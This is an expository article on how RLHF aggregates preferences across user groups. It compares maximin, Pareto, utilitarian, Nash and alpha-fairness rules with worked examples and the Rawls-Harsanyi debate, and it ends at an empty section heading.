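# Maximin and Pareto criteria for aggregating preferences across user groups in AI alignment

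## Groups, preferences and the two criteria

After training a language model on text, companies adjust it so that its answers suit its users. Much of this adjustment is guided by human judgement. People compare answers, and further training shifts the model towards the ones they preferred. But people disagree. Some want bluntness where others want tact, and what they want on religion, politics or humour often varies with age, country or belief. A single model for everybody therefore involves some trade-off between their preferences, whether or not anyone at the company chose it.

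Social choice theory studies how a group can reach a collective preference from its members' individual ones, and it provides the terms for describing such settlements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field from Condorcet and Borda in the eighteenth century to Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen in the twentieth. Its use in training language models is only a few years old, and two of its criteria recur in that work. Under maximin, the developer makes the worst-served group as well off as possible. The Pareto criterion requires only that no group be left worse off than necessary when it could be made better off without harming the others. Comparing the two takes care because maximin selects a model, while the Pareto criterion only rules some out.

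### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model, a function that scores answers, to those preferences. Then they train the language model to produce answers that score well. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Lambert says its main effect is on style and on subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, where one would expect people to differ.

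To train InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking gave six pairwise comparisons for four answers and 36 for nine. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered that rate high for such a complex task, but the contractors still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, even though they had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions. Ouyang and colleagues also wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and OpenAI's researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

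The reward model assigns a number $r(x,y)$ to each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. To connect these numbers with people's choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

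Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 3 wins 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$ over all the comparisons, which grows large when the scores contradict what people chose. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that example answers written by their contractors averaged zero. This choice is harmless with a single reward model but matters when each group has its own, as an example below will show.

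In the last step the language model becomes a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over answers, and training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include it because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy trained too hard to maximise the reward exploits the reward model's errors. If training could reach the exact optimum, the result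 would be $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, in which each response's starting probability is weighted by a factor that rises exponentially with its reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap between two scores can move a large amount of probability, so an aggregation error that looks minor in the reward model can become a major one in the finished policy.

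### What pooling does to a group's weight

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for who made the comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information "hidden context" and gives a hypothetical case. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms students who needed the grant to afford college.

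Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put the mechanism into a formula. Let $p_u$ be the probability that a member of group $u$ prefers one answer to another, and let $\eta(u)$ be the probability that a given comparison comes from that group. The pooled data then show the preference

$$p = \sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u,$$

and a single reward model that minimises the usual loss reproduces this average as closely as it can. Suppose that 80% of comparisons come from a group whose members choose the first of two answers nine times in ten, and 20% from a group whose members choose it one time in ten. The pooled preference for the first answer is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, and the reward model gives it a lead of about 1.05. Had the two groups supplied equal amounts of data, the pooled preference would have been 0.5 and the lead zero, although nobody's taste had changed.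 The policy step then widens the gap. If the starting model finds both answers equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy favours the first answer by roughly 35,000 to one. A group that supplied a fifth of the data gets its preferred answer almost never. From the same averaging Chakraborty and colleagues go on to derive a lower bound on how much a minority must lose.

The weights apply to comparisons rather than people, so a few people who submit many comparisons can outweigh many others. Early in the work behind Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers also recorded how strongly a worker preferred an answer, but apart from dropping the weakest preferences, they gave every comparison equal weight. That choice is common, and it explains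 the Pell Grant case, where each of the many people who mildly preferred something else counted as much as each of the few who needed the information.

Developers can correct for differences in how much data each group supplies, and they already make a similar correction for prompts. A prompt with nine ranked answers yields six times as many pairs as a prompt with four, and Lambert notes that it would contribute correspondingly more to the total loss. Ouyang and colleagues therefore divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs. The same method could give each group equal total weight, weight in proportion to its share of users, or any other weight the developer chose. Someone still has to choose the weights, and the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) states more generally that no way of aggregating differing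 preferences is neutral between values.

### Group utility

The alternative to pooling is to keep the groups apart until the developer has decided how to combine them. A group here means any set of users that the developer treats as one party, whether they share a demographic, a country or similar preferences. Keeping groups apart can reveal errors that don't show up in an overall figure. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) construct a case with two equally large groups, one of which chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps these two rates still matches the overall rate of 50% exactly.

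To score a policy for group $g$, developers typically fit a reward model $r_g$ to that group's own comparisons and take the average reward:

$$U_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big].$$

This number is the group's utility. It is an estimate, and it is unreliable for the groups that pooling neglects because they supply the least data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) proposes to reduce this problem by using everyone's comparisons to learn which features of an answer matter, and each group's own data only to learn how much weight that group puts on them. The definitions that follow treat the utilities as known.

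### The rules, and four policies

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. The policies that no available policy dominates make up the Pareto front. Unanimity, a closely related requirement, applies to single answers. If every annotator prefers one answer to another, the reward model should score the preferred answer higher. Halpern and colleagues treat this as a minimum requirement, since a method that violates it ignores the strongest consensus people can express.

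Every other rule turns the list of utilities into a ranking. The utilitarian rule chooses the policy with the highest sum, or the highest weighted average if some groups count for more. Nash welfare is the product of the utilities, which must be positive for the product to make sense. Halpern and colleagues illustrate the difference with one answer worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but for two people the products are 4 and 3, so Nash welfare favours the answer that benefits everyone equally.

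Under maximin, the best policy is the one with the highest minimum utility. Economists noticed it partly through the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle judges inequalities by how the worst-off fare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes maximin as putting "absolute priority on the worst-off". Leximin follows maximin and breaks ties by the second-lowest utility, then the third-lowest, and so on.

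The sum, the product and the minimum belong to a single family, the $p$-means. For $n$ groups with positive utilities,

$$M_p = \Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_g U_g^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$, the power mean is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies the same way as Nash welfare, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. A developer can therefore gradually give more weight to the worst-off by lowering $p$.

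Take two groups and four policies.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

The Pareto criterion rules out only D, since C is better than D for both groups, and B is better for group 1 and equally good for group 2. Any switch among A, B and C helps one group and hurts the other. Moving from A to B lowers group 1's utility by three units and raises group 2's by two. Moving from B to C lowers group 1's by two more and raises group 2's by one. The utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum, selects A because both moves lower the total. Nash welfare, which maximizes the product, favors only the first move and selects B. Maximin favors both moves and selects C. It would favor each move however much group 1 lost, as long as group 1 did not fall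 below group 2's level before the move.

These results depend on the utility values to different degrees. Adding 4 to all of group 2's utilities is a change that no comparison data could detect, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Policy A then becomes (10, 6), B (7, 8), C (5, 9) and D (4, 8). Maximin switches from C to B and the product from B to A, while the sum still picks A and the Pareto criterion still removes only D. Saying that group 2 is worse off than group 1 requires interpersonal comparability, the assumption that one party's level or gain can be meaningfully compared with another's. The Pareto criterion does not need this assumption, because it compares each group only with itself.

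If the original numbers hold and better training adds a fifth policy, E, with utilities (9, 5), maximin ranks C and E equally, because the lowest utility is 5 in both. But E dominates C, since group 1 gets 9 instead of 5 and group 2 loses nothing. Leximin also selects E, because it breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest utilities. In this example, E also removes most of the earlier disagreement between the rules, because it has the highest sum (14) and the highest product (45) and ties for the highest minimum. It dominates B too, and A is the only other policy left on the Pareto front. How much the rules disagree therefore also depends on what the available models can do.

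### A partial ranking and a complete one

The four original policies form six pairs. Pareto dominance orders two of them, B over D and C over D, and leaves the other four unordered, so it gives only a partial ranking. Such a ranking can rule out options but usually leaves several. Maximin gives a complete ranking, in which any two policies are either ordered or tied: C comes first, B and D tie for second, and A comes last. It ranks D above A even though D is dominated and A is on the Pareto front. This is consistent with Pareto dominance because A does not dominate D; group 2 fares better under D.

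The criteria also don't conflict over the final choice if the set of policies is finite, because at least one maximin policy is then Pareto-optimal. If another policy dominates a maximin policy, it gives every group at least as much, so its minimum is at least as high and it is a maximin policy too. Replacing the first policy with the second makes some group better off and none worse off. Repeated replacements therefore never return to an earlier policy, and in a finite set they must end at a maximin policy that nothing dominates. Leximin selects such a policy directly. In an infinite set, the replacements may never end. For example, if the policies numbered $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ give two groups utilities of $(5,\, 6 - 1/n)$, all of them have a minimum of 5 and each is dominated by the next. If the achievable utilities form a closed and bounded set, some maximin policy is always undominated.

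A developer can thus satisfy both criteria at once. Maximizing a sum of utilities with positive weights, or a product of positive utilities, also selects an option on the Pareto front. The remaining dispute is over how to choose among the options on the front. A developer can maximize the minimum utility across groups, using leximin to break ties, or use another rule, such as the sum or the product.

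A developer can also keep several models instead of selecting one. Shapira, Xiong and Singh's *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* describes a portfolio of policies that stays close to optimal across a wide range of aggregation rules, so that human decision-makers can weigh the trade-offs without first committing to a definition of social welfare. It also describes learning a collection of reward functions, each of which yields its own policy. For any two answers, the share of functions that favour one matches the share of annotators who do. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues for personalised models over a common compromise. Keeping several models removes the conflict only where different users can receive different answers. Wu and Bodhwani observe that aggregation is still useful where a system must take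 one action for everybody. In that case, the developer must still choose a point on the Pareto front.

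## Moral and axiomatic arguments for each criterion

The Pareto criterion leaves three of the four example policies to choose from. Philosophers and economists debated how to make such choices long before language models existed. Their best-known exchange concerns a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it. Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, concluded that these people would protect the worst-off position. The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, replied that they would maximise average utility. Other economists broke the competing rules down into axioms to identify the assumptions behind each one.

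### Efficiency and its limits

Rawls accepted the Pareto criterion, which he called the principle of efficiency, but considered it insufficient on its own. When two people divide a fixed stock of goods that both want, every division that leaves nothing over is efficient, including the one that gives everything to one of them. Serfdom may likewise be efficient, because any significant reform would make the landowners worse off. Under the same conditions, a system of free labour may also be efficient, because any change would make the labourers worse off. The criterion does not rank either system above the other, so any degree of inequality can satisfy it as long as nothing is wasted.

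A defender of the Pareto criterion can accept all of this and reply that it was only meant as a filter. The objection applies only to someone who treats every option on the Pareto front as equally acceptable. The criterion is appealing because it assumes little. Ng points out in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that economists can analyse Pareto optimality without the interpersonal comparisons that questions of distribution require.

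The objection also applies to the practice of allowing only changes that harm nobody, which is easy to confuse with the Pareto criterion. Under this rule, a developer that had deployed policy A could not move to B or C, because group 1 would lose. A developer that started from D could move to B or C but not to A. The result would depend on which group the first model favoured. Rawls explicitly rejected this reading, arguing that justice may require changes that harm some of the better-off.

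### Rawls's original position

Rawls singled out one point on the Pareto front by asking what principles people would agree on if none of them knew their class, their talents or their own idea of a good life. He called this imaginary situation the original position and their lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance. The people in it know general facts about economics and psychology, look after their own interests and feel no envy. They begin with equality because no one can expect more than an equal share and no one has reason to accept less. But some inequalities might leave everyone better off, for example by covering training costs and encouraging effort, and people without envy have no reason to refuse those. They decide how much inequality to allow by judging each arrangement from the position of the least advantaged.

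The parties in Rawls's original position choose two principles, with the first taking strict priority over the second. The first gives everyone equal basic liberties. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This last requirement, called the difference principle, corresponds to maximin.

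Rawls illustrated maximin reasoning with a choice among three gambles whose odds are unknown. The first pays −7, 8 or 12 (in hundreds of dollars), the second −8, 7 or 14, and the third 5, 6 or 8. Maximin selects the third because its lowest payoff is higher than the lowest payoff of either of the others. But this is an easy case for the rule, because someone who maximised the average payoff would also choose the third gamble if the three circumstances were equally likely. The averages would then be about 4.3, 4.3 and 6.3.

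Rawls thought maximin made sense for uncertain choices only when the chooser has little basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees, and would find the worst results of the other options hardly acceptable. He argued that the original position has these features to a very high degree. The veil of ignorance removes the basis for estimating probabilities, his two principles of justice secure a satisfactory minimum, and a society that maximised utility might under some conditions take away people's liberty.

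Three years later, in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguished maximin as a standard of equity from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, calling them "two very different things". He offered reasons for the equity standard that did not depend on the choice rule. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, a later critique, agrees that Rawls never required people in the original position to use the choice rule. An objection to maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty therefore does not settle whether it is a good standard of equity.

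The difference principle also has a narrower subject than its use in machine learning suggests. Rawls applied it to the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions, and to representative people in broad social positions, such as unskilled workers. He measured how well they fared by primary goods, which include rights, opportunities, income and wealth, rather than by whether their preferences were satisfied. People behind the veil of ignorance do not know their preferences, and Rawls in any case did not want to take as given the preferences that existing conditions had produced.

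A developer who maximises the lowest average reward across user groups applies maximin to a different subject, and with a different measure, than the original argument did. The conditions that favoured maximin may not hold either. Developers often have at least a rough idea of how many users belong to each group, so they are not ignorant of the probabilities, and few people would find an answer in the wrong tone intolerable. The argument applies better where a poor policy would deny a group something essential.

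### Harsanyi's version of the veil

Harsanyi considered the original position a powerful idea and noted that he had used it before Rawls, though not under that name. He thought Rawls had given it the wrong decision rule. In Harsanyi's version, a person who compares two social systems assumes the same chance, $1/n$, of taking the place of each of the $n$ members and maximises expected utility:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\,u_i .$$

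This is the society's average utility, so impartial choice leads to utilitarianism.

Average utility depends on the sizes of the groups, whereas maximin over groups does not. If a share $s$ of users belongs to group 1, the average utility is $2 + 8s$ under policy A, $4 + 3s$ under B and 5 under C. A is best if group 1 makes up more than 40% of users, B if it makes up between a third and 40%, and C if it makes up less than a third. Maximin selects C in every case, even if only one user in a thousand belongs to group 2. Whether that is a virtue depends partly on how the developer defines groups, because dividing users more finely tends to make the worst-off group smaller and worse served.

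Rawls granted that equal probabilities are reasonable if people behind the veil use probabilities at all, but he objected to using any without evidence. Harsanyi answered that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone can take one of two free bets, one that pays $100 if a candidate wins and another that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Refusing both would be foolish, and taking one implies a judgement about whether the candidate's chance is above or below one half. By the same reasoning, a person who follows maximin behind the veil acts as if almost certain to be the worst-off member of society, and Harsanyi saw no justification for that belief.

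This reply is effective against maximin as a rule for gambling, but less effective against priority for the worst-off as a standard of fairness, which Rawls defended in 1974. Harsanyi offered a moral interpretation of the equal probabilities, as a way of giving everyone's interests the same initial weight. But a defender of maximin can accept equal initial weight and still deny that a large gain to one person makes up for another's loss.

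### The aggregation theorem

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) also derives a weighted sum without using a veil of ignorance. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which applies welfare economics to automated control systems, summarises the premises: individuals and society both satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. With groups in place of individuals, one proof is as follows.

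1. The options include lotteries. Each group ranks all of them consistently, its ranking does not jump when probabilities change slightly, and mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportion never reverses their order (the independence axiom). A utility function $U_g$ then represents the group's ranking, and the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its parts: $U_g(pL + (1-p)M) = p\,U_g(L) + (1-p)\,U_g(M)$.
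2. Society's ranking satisfies the same axioms, so a function $W$ with the same averaging property represents it.
3. If two lotteries give every group the same utility, society is indifferent between them. $W$ therefore depends only on the list of group utilities: $W(L) = f(U_1(L), \dots, U_n(L))$.
4. Let $L$ and $M$ have the utility lists $u$ and $v$. Their mixture has the list $pu + (1-p)v$ and the social value $p\,W(L) + (1-p)\,W(M)$. Hence $f(pu + (1-p)v) = p f(u) + (1-p) f(v)$.
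5. A function with this property is linear apart from a constant, so

$$W = b + \sum_g a_g U_g .$$

6. Suppose that for each group there are two lotteries that differ in utility for that group alone. If society must side with the only group that cares, every weight $a_g$ is positive.

The theorem applies to language models because a policy is a lottery over responses, and a group's utility, as defined earlier, is an average over them. Suppose one answer gives two groups rewards of 10 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 10. A policy that always gives the same answer has a minimum of 0. A policy that chooses between them with equal probability gives each group 5 on average, so maximin ranks it higher. But under independence, society should be indifferent between two equally good options and a coin toss between them. Anyone who applies maximin to average rewards therefore has to reject independence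 for society. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued for rejecting it because a coin toss gives both sides a chance, which seems fairer than always favouring one.

The alternative is to take the minimum for each response and then average those minimums. The random policy now scores 0, like the two it mixes, and independence holds. But this version violates the Pareto criterion for lotteries, because it ranks an answer that gives both groups 4 above the random policy, although each group would prefer the random policy's average of 5. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* draws the same distinction between judging expectations and judging results, and interprets Rawls as judging expectations. The average fairly describes how the model serves a user who asks hundreds of questions, but it may not do so for a single question about a medical emergency.

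The theorem does not specify the weights. A developer can double a group's utilities and halve its weight without changing $W$, so "equal weights" has no meaning until the scales are comparable. The utilities in the theorem also differ from well-being. Rawls objected that utility functions derived from choices under risk mostly reflect people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that they reflect how much people care, since someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must want the $1,000 very badly. Such choices may reflect both, and we cannot separate the two from choices alone. If people's utility is the square root of their well-being, for example, a sum of utilities ranks well-being of (5, 5) above (9, 1), although total well-being is the same. The theorem's weighted sum can thus give some priority to the worse-off, depending on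 what the utilities measure.

### Large losses for small gains

Harsanyi argued against maximin mostly with examples. In one, a New Yorker must choose between a dull, badly paid local job and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst possible result of taking the Chicago job is dying in a crash, so maximin requires the New Yorker to stay, however safe the plane is. Harsanyi allowed that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but only where maximising expected utility would lead to nearly the same ones, as it does in Rawls's three gambles.

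His moral examples have the same form. Two patients have pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The difference principle requires giving it to the cancer patient, who is worse off, to prolong life by several months. Common sense favors giving it to the other patient, who would return to health. Harsanyi also imagined a very expensive treatment that would slightly help one severely disabled person. Society could pay for it only by denying some of its most brilliant members any higher education. The difference principle would require the treatment no matter how many people lost their education.

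Rawls appealed to Kant's rule that people should treat one another as ends and never merely as means. He thought we break that rule when we set aside one person's interests because others would benefit more. Harsanyi answered that refusing someone a resource to which they have no prior claim does not treat them merely as a means. He added that even if it did, overriding one person's urgent need to meet another's trivial one would break the rule more seriously.

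In his 1974 paper, Rawls replied that maximin is a principle for large institutions and does not apply to a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". He restated the medical example as a national policy affecting hundreds of thousands of patients, and asked at what number of people morality was supposed to change. He is right that the number of people cannot be what matters, but Rawls's restriction has other grounds. The basic structure of society shapes people's whole lives, and the difference principle operates within a system of equal liberties.

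*A Theory of Justice* contains a better reply. Rawls considered the complaint that a billion dollars for the better-off should not depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny, and answered that such choices do not arise in practice. He argued that with equal liberties, open positions and competitive markets, raising the prospects of the better-off also steadily improves the position of the worst-off, up to a point. He also described chain connection, a condition under which any advantage that helps the worst-off also helps everyone between them and the best-off. Where it holds, maximin and the average often recommend the same changes. Kenneth Arrow thought the two principles would have very similar consequences in the real world. Harsanyi agreed about most situations but thought there were some important exceptions.

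For a developer, Rawls's reply is an empirical claim about the available policies. Competition and education may spread gains through an economy, but no comparable mechanism improves a model's answers to one group when its answers to another improve. The move from B to C loses only two units for each unit gained, but another front might contain a step that loses a hundred, and maximin would require that step too. The reply therefore defends maximin only where the developer has examined the front and found no such step.

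### The axioms behind leximin

The axiomatic approach identifies which rankings of utility lists satisfy a given set of requirements. Four requirements account for most of the disagreement.

*Anonymity* means that exchanging two groups' utilities makes no difference, so (10, 2) and (2, 10) rank equally. *Strong Pareto* means that a list ranks above any other that it Pareto-dominates. The weak version applies only when every group gains. *Separability* means that a group that fares equally well under two policies has no influence on how they rank. *Hammond equity*, from the economist Peter Hammond, deals with conflicts between two groups $i$ and $j$ when nobody else is affected. If

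$$u_i < v_i \le v_j < u_j,$$

then $v$ is at least as good as $u$. Group $i$ is worse off than $j$ to begin with and gains, while $j$ loses but does not fall below $i$. The sizes of the gain and the loss do not matter. The axiom approves a move from (2, 10) to (2.01, 3).

Plain maximin violates strong Pareto, as its tie between C and the improved policy E showed. It satisfies weak Pareto, because the minimum must rise if every group gains. It also violates separability. With three groups, it ranks (5, 3, 1) and (4, 4, 1) equally because both have a minimum of 1. If the third group's score changes from 1 to 10 under both policies, maximin prefers (4, 4, 10) to (5, 3, 10), even though the choice still doesn't affect that group. Leximin prefers the (4, 4) policy in both cases.

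In 1976 Hammond derived leximin from anonymity, strong Pareto and his equity axiom. With two groups, anonymity allows a developer to write each list of utilities with the lower one first, say $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$. If $a = c$, the list with the higher second number wins by strong Pareto. If $c > a$ and $d \ge b$, then $(c, d)$ wins, also by strong Pareto. If $c > a$ and $d < b$, let $c'$ be a number between $a$ and $c$. Hammond equity makes $(c', d)$ at least as good as $(a, b)$, and strong Pareto makes $(c, d)$ better than $(c', d)$, so $(c, d)$ wins. For policies B (4, 7) and C (5, 5), the intermediate list could be (4.5, 5). The list with the higher minimum therefore always wins, and the second number matters only when the minimums are equal.

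With more groups, the argument repeats the same step, which shows where Harsanyi's counterexamples come from. For example, Hammond equity allows a move from (1, 9, 9) to (1.3, 3, 9) and then to (1.6, 3, 3). By strong Pareto, (2, 3, 3) is better still, because the worst-off group gains and the others lose nothing. The same chain works with a thousand groups at 9, each giving up six units in turn for a tiny gain to the worst-off group. Each step involves only two groups and looks like a modest preference for the worse-off one, but the total loss can grow without limit while the total gain stays small. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must reject Hammond equity, unless they are willing to give up anonymity, strong Pareto or consistent ranking, and few people are.

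In 1977, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers derived leximin from a different set of conditions. They assumed strong Pareto, anonymity and separability, and allowed only comparisons of who is better off than whom. Only leximin and its mirror image, which gives absolute priority to the best-off, satisfy these conditions, and a very mild equity requirement rules out the mirror image. Hall and colleagues describe a parallel result for plain maximin. The result assumes weak Pareto and requires the ranking to be continuous, so that small errors in the utilities cannot overturn it. The possible rules then rank options by the utility of a single position, such as the best-off, the median or the worst-off, and an equity requirement like Hammond's selects the worst-off.

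| Rule | Strong Pareto | Separability | Hammond equity | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Nash welfare, positive utilities | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Maximin | no | no | yes | yes |
| Leximin | yes | yes | yes | no |

All four rules satisfy anonymity. Leximin violates continuity because its tie-break depends on exact equality. It ranks (5, 9) above (5, 5), but it ranks (4.999, 9) below (5, 5). Exact ties almost never occur when developers estimate group utilities from limited data, so leximin will usually make the same choice as maximin, including choosing (5, 5) over (4.999, 9).

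### Rules between the sum and the minimum

A developer who rejects Hammond equity does not have to adopt the plain sum. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism*, an essay on the whole dispute, concludes that the argument for maximin is not compelling, but that adding utilities is only one possible function among many that morality might require us to maximise. With at least three groups, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and continuity together lead to a sum of the form $\sum_g h(U_g)$, where $h$ is an increasing function. If multiplying all utilities by the same positive number must not change the ranking, and $h$ must not favour the better-off, only one family remains:

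$$W_\alpha = \begin{cases} \displaystyle\sum_g \frac{U_g^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \alpha \ge 0,\ \alpha \neq 1,\\[2ex] \displaystyle\sum_g \log U_g & \alpha = 1. \end{cases}$$

Anthony Atkinson introduced this form in 1970 to measure income inequality, and network engineers later adopted it as alpha-fairness for sharing bandwidth. It ranks policies the same way as the $p$-means introduced earlier, with $p = 1 - \alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the sum, and $\alpha = 1$ gives Nash welfare. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the ranking approaches leximin.

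For small changes, a unit of utility for one group counts $2^\alpha$ times as much as a unit for a group that is twice as well off. That is twice as much at $\alpha = 1$, four times at $\alpha = 2$, and about a thousand times at $\alpha = 10$. In the four-policy example, A is best when $\alpha$ is below about 0.38, B when it is between 0.38 and about 2.5, and C when it is higher. Any finite $\alpha$ gives priority to the worse-off while limiting what others must give up for a small gain. This answers the billion-dollar objection better than claiming that the case will not arise. But the developer has to defend a particular value of $\alpha$, and the utilities must be positive and have a meaningful zero.

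### What each rule has to compare

The earlier example added 4 to all of group 2's utilities. If the developer doubles them instead, the policies become A (10, 4), B (7, 8), C (5, 10) and D (4, 8). The developer could also take the square root of both groups' utilities.

| Rule | Original | Group 2 plus 4 | Group 2 doubled | Square root of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | removes D | removes D | removes D | removes D |
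| Sum | A | A | B and C tie | B |
| Nash welfare | B | A | B | B |
| Maximin | C | B | B | C |

The Pareto front is the same in every column. The maximin choice stays the same under any increasing change applied equally to both groups, but it can change if only group 2's utilities are altered. Under policy B, group 2 is the worse-off group in the original numbers, but doubling its utilities makes group 1 the worse-off group. The policy with the highest sum stays the same when a constant is added, but it can change when the scale changes, because the sum depends on the size of gains and losses.

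Hall and colleagues use such invariances to match rules to the information available. A designer who can tell only which party is worse off has reason to use maximin, and one who can compare gains but not levels has reason to use the sum. Rawls considered it an advantage of the difference principle that it requires only identifying the least favoured person and what that person would rationally prefer. Harsanyi agreed that maximin depends less on detailed comparisons and thought this made it a useful approximation in studies of taxation. But the two rules also need different kinds of information. A developer might know that a change matters twice as much to one group as to another without knowing which group is worse off.

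Hall and colleagues cite a result for cases where neither levels nor gains can be compared across parties. It states that, with at least three options, the only complete rankings that satisfy weak Pareto, continuity and independence of irrelevant alternatives are dictatorial, meaning that one party's preferences decide everything. (Independence here means that the ranking of two options depends only on how the parties evaluate those two.) The way out is to add a fixed benchmark outcome and rank options by the product of the parties' gains over it. Rescaling any party's utilities doesn't change which option has the largest product, and neither does adding a constant, because it raises the benchmark by the same amount. A developer could use the model before preference training as the benchmark, provided that every candidate policy improves on it for every group. The choice of benchmark matters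 a great deal, because one that already serves a group well leaves that group with smaller gains.

Harsanyi thought comparisons between people were unavoidable and often reliable. People make them whenever they decide which friend needs their time more. He argued that, in principle, these comparisons rest on the assumption that the same psychological laws govern everyone, so anyone with another person's biology and life history would have that person's preferences too. This gives the comparisons a meaning, but a developer still needs a way to obtain them from a reward model.

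### Levelling down

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a different objection to theories that value equality for its own sake. If inequality is bad in itself, reducing the better-off to the level of the worse-off is an improvement in at least one respect, even when nobody benefits. A change from (10, 2) to (2, 2) is an example, and most people find it hard to see anything good in it.

Measures of inequality are open to this objection. Hall and colleagues give an example in which one outcome costs two parties 1 and 2, and another costs them 3 each. The Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, ranks the second outcome higher because it is perfectly equal, although both parties are worse off. An egalitarian can reply that equality is one value among several and that the loss of welfare outweighs it here. This reply defends egalitarianism, but it also implies that a developer should not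 optimise an equality measure alone.

Maximin never favours levelling down, because levelling down does not raise the lowest utility. But plain maximin is indifferent between (10, 2) and (2, 2), so a developer who trained only on the lowest utility would have no reason to preserve group 1's higher utility. Leximin and every rule in Atkinson's family with finite $\alpha$ favour (10, 2). Those rules fit what Parfit called the priority view, on which benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is and equality has no value of its own. The move from A to C also lowers the better-off group's utility, but group 2 gains from it, so any complaint has to be about how much group 1 loses relative to what group 2 gains.

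### Unjust and adaptive preferences

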